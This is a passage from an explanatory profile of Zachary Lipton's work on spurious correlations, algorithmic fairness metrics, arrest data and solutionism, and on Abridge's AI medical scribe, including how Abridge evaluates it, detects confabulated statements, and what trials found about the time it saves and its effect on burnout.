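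The method did less well in later tests on other tasks. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected rewritten sentences for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that models trained with these sentences did no better on new kinds of text than those trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes did worse on difficult examples.

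Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation. If a worker makes the statement "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to rely on the verb and may miss a change from "two" to "three". In one of their experiments, a model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 55 percent on examples where the edit added or removed a "not", while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69 percent. They also proved a version of this for a simplified linear model in which the genuine and spurious signals are equally strong. In that model, edits that change less than about 77 percent of the genuine signal, measured by its squared strength, make the model perform worse than no edits at all.

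Joshi and He also found that the edited sentences strengthened an existing spurious pattern, the link between words like "not" and contradiction. The edits helped only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On new text, they raised BERT's score by half a point but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, by almost four points.

Results on sentiment have held up better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings this worked better than the workers' small edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) used language models both to write the reversed examples and to reject bad ones. Lipton's definition of a spurious pattern doesn't depend on these scores, but his remedy works only if the edits cover most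 of what makes an answer right.

### Seventy-two parities and no definition

A model that relies on no spurious patterns can still contribute to an unfair decision. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021), which Lipton co-wrote, traces much of the research on fairness to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly marked a larger share of the Black defendants as dangerous. Critics replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Each side was using a fairness metric, a statistical equality between groups proposed as a test of fairness.

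Researchers then proved that the two tests conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 500 people, including 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20 percent. In the second, it flags 200 people, including 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, or 5 percent. The flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

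There are so many of these metrics that people in the field like to say they have 72 definitions of fairness. Lipton told Biewald that these are 72 equalities, each written in terms of a person's recorded traits, group, predicted outcome and actual outcome, and that none of them defines fairness. He argued that to say what is fair, one must also know what caused the difference between the groups, what the decision will do to people, and who has the right or the duty to step in.

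Lipton compared university admissions with the certification of surgeons, which can look identical in a data set. He favours admissions decisions that produce a more diverse class, and says this is his own political position. He fears that certifying surgeons by different standards for different groups would backfire, because patients who knew about it might treat the surgeons differently. Opponents of affirmative action say much the same about university degrees, so the contrast is less secure than he makes it sound. It depends on how patients and employers behave, which, as he argued, can't be determined from a false positive rate.

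Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, connect this argument to an old one in political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just world and tries to close the gap between it and ours. Non-ideal theory begins with an actual injustice and asks what causes it, who should correct it and what would work. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson showed how the first approach can mislead. A just society would be blind to race, so someone might conclude that we should end every policy that takes account of race, including those meant to repair past discrimination. Fazelpour and Lipton think that most fairness metrics make this mistake on a small scale, and they give several examples:

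- A judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally and wrongs many of the prisoners.
- White students may be under-represented at a university relative to Asian students, and Black students relative to white ones. A metric registers the same kind of gap in both cases, although discrimination produced the second, while the first arose in spite of it.
- Some algorithms must admit men and women at equal rates without looking at gender. In data on graduate admissions in computer science, one did so by favouring applicants in subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied in machine learning, where they were scarcest, lost out.

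Fazelpour and Lipton also interpret the conflict over COMPAS differently from people who take the proofs to show that fairness is impossible. They argue that a decision-maker controls only the predictions, and that no choice of predictions could immediately undo an inequality that many other people and institutions produced.

### Predicting arrests instead of crimes

In the Compass Datacenters interview, Lipton said ethical questions concern the decision, not the algorithm. Nobody cares how a program chooses between two breakfast cereals, but it matters a great deal how one helps decide who goes to jail. He pointed out that courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record whom the police arrested.

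Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group commit an offence. The police patrol the first group's streets more heavily and arrest 100 of its offenders, but only 50 of the second group's. An accurate model of arrests therefore gives members of the first group an average risk of 10 percent and members of the second 5 percent, although the two groups are equally likely to offend. A held-out test set would not reveal the error, because its labels are also arrests.

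Forcing the model to give both groups the same average score would be right in this case. But suppose that 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second commit offences, and that the police arrest half the offenders in each. The records would again show 100 arrests and 50, but the same correction would hide a real difference. Only someone who knew how the police worked could tell which case applied.

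Fogliato and colleagues compared arrests with offences in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For violent crime, the bias was the opposite of the one in Lipton's example. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the cases with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. For robbery, the figures were 36 and 19 percent. The gaps for murder and rape were small.

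Geography explains much of this. In Memphis, 89 percent of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26 percent of those assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57 percent of the offenders were Black, and 54 percent of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each place, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may help them less. They could study only crimes that the police knew about, and they cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. So arrest is a poor stand-in for crime, as Lipton said, but the direction of the error depends on the crime and the place.

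### "Fairwashing" and solutionism

TWIML's summary of its July 2019 interview with Lipton lists "fairwashing" as a topic, along with machine learning's lack of language for abstract ethical behaviour. The summary doesn't define the word or report what he said about it. "Fairwashing" usually means using a claim of fairness to make a questionable system look acceptable, by analogy with "greenwashing".

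In the titles of two talks the following winter, Lipton warned of solutionism, which means treating a social or institutional problem as if a technical fix could settle it. In the abstract for the first, at a 2019 workshop, he wrote that the ethics of AI depends on how our data come about and what automated decisions do to people, and that the proposed technical solutions do not address either directly. He ended by asking when today's systems should be "off the table altogether". The abstract for the second, a Toronto talk called *Fairness, Interpretability and the Dangers of Solutionism* (2020), is nearly identical and ends with the same question.

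Lipton makes the full argument in his paper with Fazelpour. When the public is suspicious of an automated system, a company that wants to profit from it can leave the system much as it is, choose one metric that the system satisfies, and claim a "certificate of fairness". Fazelpour and Lipton name Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single metric. They partly blame researchers, who invited such claims by calling their metrics definitions of fairness.

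At the Carnegie Council panel, Lipton said he would rule out using machine learning, at least with the technology of the time, for decisions that require a fair procedure, such as whether to jail someone before trial. Nobody would accept jailing people who had committed no crime just because a model gave them a 20 percent chance of committing one. He found it incoherent to accept this once someone has been arrested, since the law still presumes that person innocent.

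Lipton himself then raised the objection that judges are biased too, and that a flawed program might still produce less racial disparity than they do. He did not claim to have evidence against this. He answered that people can appeal against a judge's ruling or challenge a police department, and that they may lose this gradual way of correcting mistakes once a system has official approval. Kristian Lum, the statistician on the panel, said the comparison leaves out other options, such as a new law or policy that might be better than both the judge and the program.

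Lum also described Alex Albright's study of what happened when judges began to see risk scores. As she recalled it, judges had treated defendants of similar risk alike, whatever their race, but once they saw the scores, they gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt more often. If her summary is right, checking the scores alone would have missed the harm, which came from how the judges used them. Keeping a human in charge therefore does not guarantee a fair result.

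### What the metrics are good for

The best reply to Lipton is that institutions seldom explain themselves until someone presents them with figures. Deborah Raji, who audits systems already in use, told the panel that an audit tries to trace a harm, such as a refused loan, to a decision someone made about the data, the target or the algorithm. The findings can support a lawsuit or a campaign, or force a company to withdraw the product. Engineers often told her that the model had simply learned to use postcodes, which overlooks the fact that someone chose the data. Lum added that unexpected gaps between groups are a good place to start looking for measurement errors, and that this check is difficult when an organisation refuses to record race or gender.

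Lipton accepts much of this. He and Fazelpour call many of the metrics useful diagnostics that can alert people to a disparity worth investigating. In the ProPublica report, for example, a comparison of error rates made a little-known program the subject of a national argument. The reply shows why the metrics are worth keeping, but it doesn't answer Lipton's objection to treating a passed test as proof that a decision is just.

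Raji made a similar distinction. A carmaker can recall a model with bad brakes, she said, but a recall does not address the complaint that cars pollute. Facial recognition harms people when it misidentifies them, and it threatens their privacy when it works. An audit of error rates can detect misidentification, but the threat to privacy requires a decision about whether to use the technology at all.

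The non-ideal approach, however, requires a causal account of an injustice and a judgement about who is responsible, and companies and courts can dispute both for years. A rule that companies must publish their error rates for each group is crude but much easier to enforce.

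## Putting language models into hospitals at Abridge

Lipton's sharpest criticism was of systems that make decisions about people, but the product he went on to build at Abridge is for ambient documentation. It records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the recording.

Lipton described how Abridge's software worked on the Super Data Science Podcast in March 2024. A doctor opens an app on a phone, picks the patient from the day's schedule and starts recording. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and other models identify who spoke and when. The software sorts what people said into the parts of a note, such as the history of the illness, the medication list and the plan, and language models summarise it. The draft then appears in the patient's electronic record for the doctor to correct, complete and sign.

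Lipton gave two reasons for starting with notes. The first is that doctors and patients have already said most of what a note needs, including the diagnosis, the treatment and any referral. He thought an assistant who sat in the room and knew some medicine could write a draft 90 or 95 percent complete, and the doctor would add whatever nobody had said aloud. The second is that drafting is safer than deciding. Software that ordered drugs without a doctor's review would be very different, he said, from "the world's smartest auto-complete". He did not want to copy Elon Musk, who had promised full self-driving ahead of the technology.

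### Two hours of paperwork for every hour of care

Lipton said that doctors do two hours of clerical work for every hour they spend with patients, and Amplify Partners repeated the figure in 2025. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016) reported a similar ratio, based on 430 hours of observing 57 American physicians. They spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on the electronic record and desk work, or about 1.8 hours for each hour of contact. The 21 who kept diaries reported another one or two hours of work each night. The practices were high performers that had volunteered, so they may not be typical.

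The figure accurately summarizes that study. But record and desk work includes tasks such as reading test results, and a note-writing tool can save only the time spent on notes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures. Before adopting AI scribes, clinicians at five academic health systems spent about 7.4 hours in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled appointments, including 2.7 hours on documentation. Even a tool that eliminated all documentation time would leave almost two-thirds of the time in the record.

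### New words and moving parts

Abridge at first relied on other companies' speech recognition. Lipton recalled that the available systems correctly transcribed about 4 percent of medical terms that had come into use after the systems' training data ended. One wrote "COBRA-19" for "COVID-19", and "Ozempic" could become "Olympic".

He used Bayes' rule to explain the problem. To choose between two words, a recogniser in effect multiplies how well each fits the sound by how likely each was beforehand. Suppose the sound fits "Ozempic" a hundred times better than "Olympic". If the model has never been trained on "Ozempic" and gives it a prior probability of zero, the product is zero, and the recogniser chooses "Olympic" however clearly the doctor speaks. So Abridge collects the names of new drugs and diseases and gives the model examples of them in context. Doctors also report misspellings, and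 some expected a fix within two hours because they thought they were typing to the AI.

Abridge's *Becoming the Benchmark for Healthcare AI* reports that the company's system made 83 percent fewer errors transcribing new medications than the next-best commercial system. Abridge made this comparison itself, and the relative figure could mean 5 errors per hundred names instead of 30, or 1 instead of 6.

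The parts of the system also depend on each other, so a change to the speech recogniser causes a distribution shift for every model that uses its transcripts. If a new recogniser transcribes every hesitation, for example, the summariser receives text unlike the text it was tuned on, and the notes may get worse even though the transcripts got better. Lipton said the lazy solution is to freeze each part once it works, after which every improvement becomes a "bandaid" on the output. He wanted to improve all the parts at once, which meant testing the whole chain from audio to note and, in the end, having clinicians read the notes. He admitted that his academic work on distribution shift, which began by assuming what could change and what could not, had not quite prepared him for this.

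### Learning without a right answer

A transcript has a fairly natural score, the share of words the software gets wrong, but a note has no such score. Lipton told Amplify Partners that translation has the same difficulty, since a translation can be correct without matching the one in the data set. Doctors' own notes are also a poor standard, because a doctor may have had 15 minutes to write two pages.

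Abridge therefore learns partly from users' judgements. Lipton contrasted supervised learning, in which a model copies examples of the right output, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from how good its own output was. Reinforcement learning can keep improving a system even when "nobody knows what perfect looks like". He called OpenAI "a great pioneer" for training ChatGPT on people's preferences. OpenAI released a version, collected reactions for some time while training the next version in the background, and could return to the old version if users liked the new one less. Abridge uses doctors' ratings and edits in a similar way. It doesn't update its models after every comment, because any change to a complicated model can break something else.

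Lipton pointed out that someone who compares two notes without checking the conversation can easily prefer the one that reads better, even if it is false. Edits are also hard to interpret, since a doctor may leave a sentence alone because it is correct or because they haven't read it.

Lipton's rule for choosing models was "You need to earn the right to be elegant", meaning that Abridge should ship an in-house model only when it is the best one available. The company replaced outside speech recognition with its own once its own was faster, cheaper and more accurate, "and not a moment before". When it has no data for a new feature, it often starts with general-purpose language models, and may switch to its own as feedback accumulates. Abridge still seems to follow the rule. In 2026, it credited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a 25 percent relative gain in specificity on Abridge's own test of clinical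 quality, which it would have had little reason to advertise if it cared mainly about using its own models.

### Testing a new version

A new version first has to pass automated tests. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (2024), which Lipton co-wrote, describes measuring precision and recall for medical concepts. If a note should mention 20 concepts and mentions 18, of which 17 are right, its precision is 17 out of 18 and its recall is 17 out of 20. Low precision suggests invented content, and low recall suggests omissions. Abridge's clinicians also spot-check notes during development.

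Clinicians then compare notes from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. They mark specific faults and choose the note they prefer. A statistical test runs as their choices come in, so the comparison can end once one version has clearly won.

But repeated testing makes a false winner more likely. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the company tests for a difference after every 100 choices, up to 500, using a 5 percent threshold. A single test at the end would produce a false winner 5 percent of the time, but testing five times raises that to about 14 percent. Five independent tests would raise it to 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), but here each test includes the earlier choices, so the results tend to agree. With 50 tests the risk is about 32 percent, and someone who tests after every choice and continues indefinitely is certain to find a false winner eventually. To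 keep the total risk at 5 percent over five tests, the company could use a threshold of about 1.6 percent each time. Lipton described a correction of this kind, which widens the margin of error to allow for all the tests.

The correction does not help detect rare faults. If a new version makes a dangerous mistake in one note in 1,000, a comparison based on 500 conversations has a 61 percent chance of missing it. This is a good reason to release the version in stages, as Abridge does next. The first users are trained early adopters, some of whom talk to the company every day. Wider groups follow if the early adopters' ratings and comments are good. The company also runs A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one.

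Hospitals have less control over all this than Abridge does. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) described testing Abridge at UW Health in Wisconsin. They noted that the hospital could not control sudden updates and got no notice of them, so the scribe might work differently in week 15 than in week 2. They built their own monitoring to detect unexpected changes in how clinicians used the software and in the time clinicians spent on notes.

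### Does linked evidence keep the doctor in charge?

Lipton knew that people might rely on the software too much once it worked well. His main answer is linked evidence, an Abridge feature that lets a doctor who doubts a sentence in the draft note highlight it, read the matching part of the transcript and listen to the recording. Searching the transcript for the note's words would often fail, because the patient may have said "heart attack" where the note has "myocardial infarction". Lipton argued that "nobody's worried that microphones hallucinate", so doctors don't have to trust the company.

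This is a good tool for checking statements in the note, because it makes checking much quicker and lets the doctor settle a doubt from the original recording. But the search starts from a passage in the note, so if the patient mentioned chest pain and the draft left it out, the doctor has nothing to highlight and must remember the remark or read the transcript.

The tool also works only if doctors use it, and Abridge does not appear to have published how often they do. Lipton said that 99 percent of the time they get straight to the evidence, which is reassuring about the product but gives them little reason to keep clicking. A doctor who has checked 50 sentences and found support for all of them may sensibly stop checking, which makes the rare error more likely to reach the record.

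Abridge has also tried to remove errors before the doctor sees the draft. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025), which Lipton also co-wrote, sorts statements by how far the conversation supports them and by how much harm they could do. Mentioning diabetes in a note is a reasonable inference if the doctor discussed only metformin and a blood sugar test. Writing that the patient denies chest pain when the patient reported it contradicts the conversation and could be dangerous. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 examples to find unsupported statements, and a second system corrects or deletes them, or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. In one example, a patient says Prozac and then corrects it to Lexapro, and the system changes the draft to match.

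Abridge's model caught 97 percent of unsupported statements on the company's own benchmark, while GPT-4o caught 82 percent. Lipton's own standards suggest several questions about this result. GPT-4o was already more than a year old. The benchmark includes true statements that Abridge altered to make them false, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes its software makes. The paper gives no false alarm rate, although a detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100 percent of unsupported statements. It also doesn't cover omissions or report how many errors remain in the notes doctors receive.

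Outside evidence on errors is thinner than the evidence on time. At UW Health, Afshar and Baumann reported scores for 7,966 notes, apparently assigned by a language model. The average was 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions. The standard deviation for accuracy was 0.93, so some notes must have scored below 4. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, asked doctors who used two rival products, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answer was close to "occasionally". That counts only the errors doctors noticed, and doctors who relied too much on the software would notice fewer.

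### What the trials found

The best outside test of Abridge is the UW Health trial, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025 and was not funded by Abridge. Afshar and Baumann's team randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get the software in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week period, with those still waiting as a comparison group. Burnout fell by 20 percent, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the p-value of 0.04 was above the trial's significance threshold of 0.025, which was stricter than usual because the trial had two main outcomes.

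UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reported that documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day. But Rethinking Clinical Trials gives 30 minutes as the reduction in work outside working hours, and 21 minutes as the reduction in time spent on notes. Afshar and Baumann found that their method of scaling the data to an eight-hour day had created some extreme values. When they removed these, the saving in after-hours work shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes barely changed, at about 20 minutes.

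Rotenstein and colleagues had a much larger sample, but most of the clinicians who got the software had chosen to use it. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had clinicians try two unnamed products in random order. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared clinicians in six health systems before and after they started using Abridge. It is the weakest of these studies because it had no control group. Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025) also reports that Abridge's chief clinical officer organised the software's use in those systems.

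| Study | Design | Software | Time | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised, 66 clinicians | Abridge | About 20 fewer minutes on notes per 8-hour day | Down 20% |
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised, 238 physicians | DAX, Nabla | 9.5% less time on notes with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Signs of improvement with both |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Randomised order, 160 clinicians, no group without software | Two unnamed products | After-hours work largely unchanged | Down with both |
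| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 users compared with 6,772 non-users | Abridge, DAX, Ambience | 16 fewer minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, no clear change after hours | Not measured |
| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes* | Before and after, 263 clinicians | Abridge | Less documentation after hours | From 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians |

Saving doctors 16 to 20 minutes is useful, but it is far short of the two hours in Lipton's figure. In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits saved more, 27 minutes, but Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* says only 32 percent of users did so. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout. Doctors may feel better because they can look at the patient instead of the screen,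 as clinicians in the UW Health trial told interviewers. Their burnout scores could also partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool, since everyone knew when they had it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence as limited, and its estimates are consistent with no effect on burnout in a new setting.

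The benefit also depends on what the software replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's note with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Notes on children were also worse with Abridge. But human scribes cost more. After its trial, UW Health cut the number of clinicians with a remote scribe from 250 to 35 and reported savings of $4.4 million.

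### From notes to advice

In 2024, Lipton said he wanted to help doctors make better decisions. He said he spent little time thinking about how to make decisions without a doctor and did not aspire to it. He said a first step was to give doctors back their time. As a second, he imagined software that would let a doctor review a visit, see which treatments other specialists might have recommended, and follow links to the medical literature.

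Abridge now sells a version of this second step, and offers it during the working day as well as afterwards. The Abridge Assistant uses the patient's chart to answer clinical questions, and cites its sources. HIT Consultant reported that the advice drew first on UpToDate, a medical reference work, and that material from two leading journals would follow. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) described the assistant's extension to all of the company's partner health systems. The company has also moved into insurance claims and nursing (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*).

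Lipton has kept giving interviews, but only short passages from the later ones are available in writing. In October 2025, Abridge quoted him as wanting "to support doctors for the entirety of their visits". In an undated interview, he talked about combining several doctors' conversations in a hospital or emergency department into a single document. Neither passage mentions clinical advice, so the 2024 interview is still the best source in writing for his views on it.

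As with notes, the safeguard is the clinician's judgment. Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* explains that the answers appear in a panel beside the note and that clinicians choose whether to act on them. Before release, the company scores answers against lists of relevant content that several physicians have drawn up from real visits.

That safeguard is weaker for advice. A doctor can check a note against the recording and their own memory of the visit. But a doctor who asks which drug to prescribe may not know the answer, and the recording won't contain it. A citation lets them check what a guideline says, but not whether the guideline suits a patient with three other diseases or whether the answer left out a better treatment. An answer can also contain all the relevant content and still lead to worse treatment, so the physicians' lists have the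 limit that Lipton described in 2020 when he separated predictions from decisions. To find out whether the advice helps patients, Abridge or a hospital would have to compare outcomes for patients whose doctors have it with outcomes for patients whose doctors don't.
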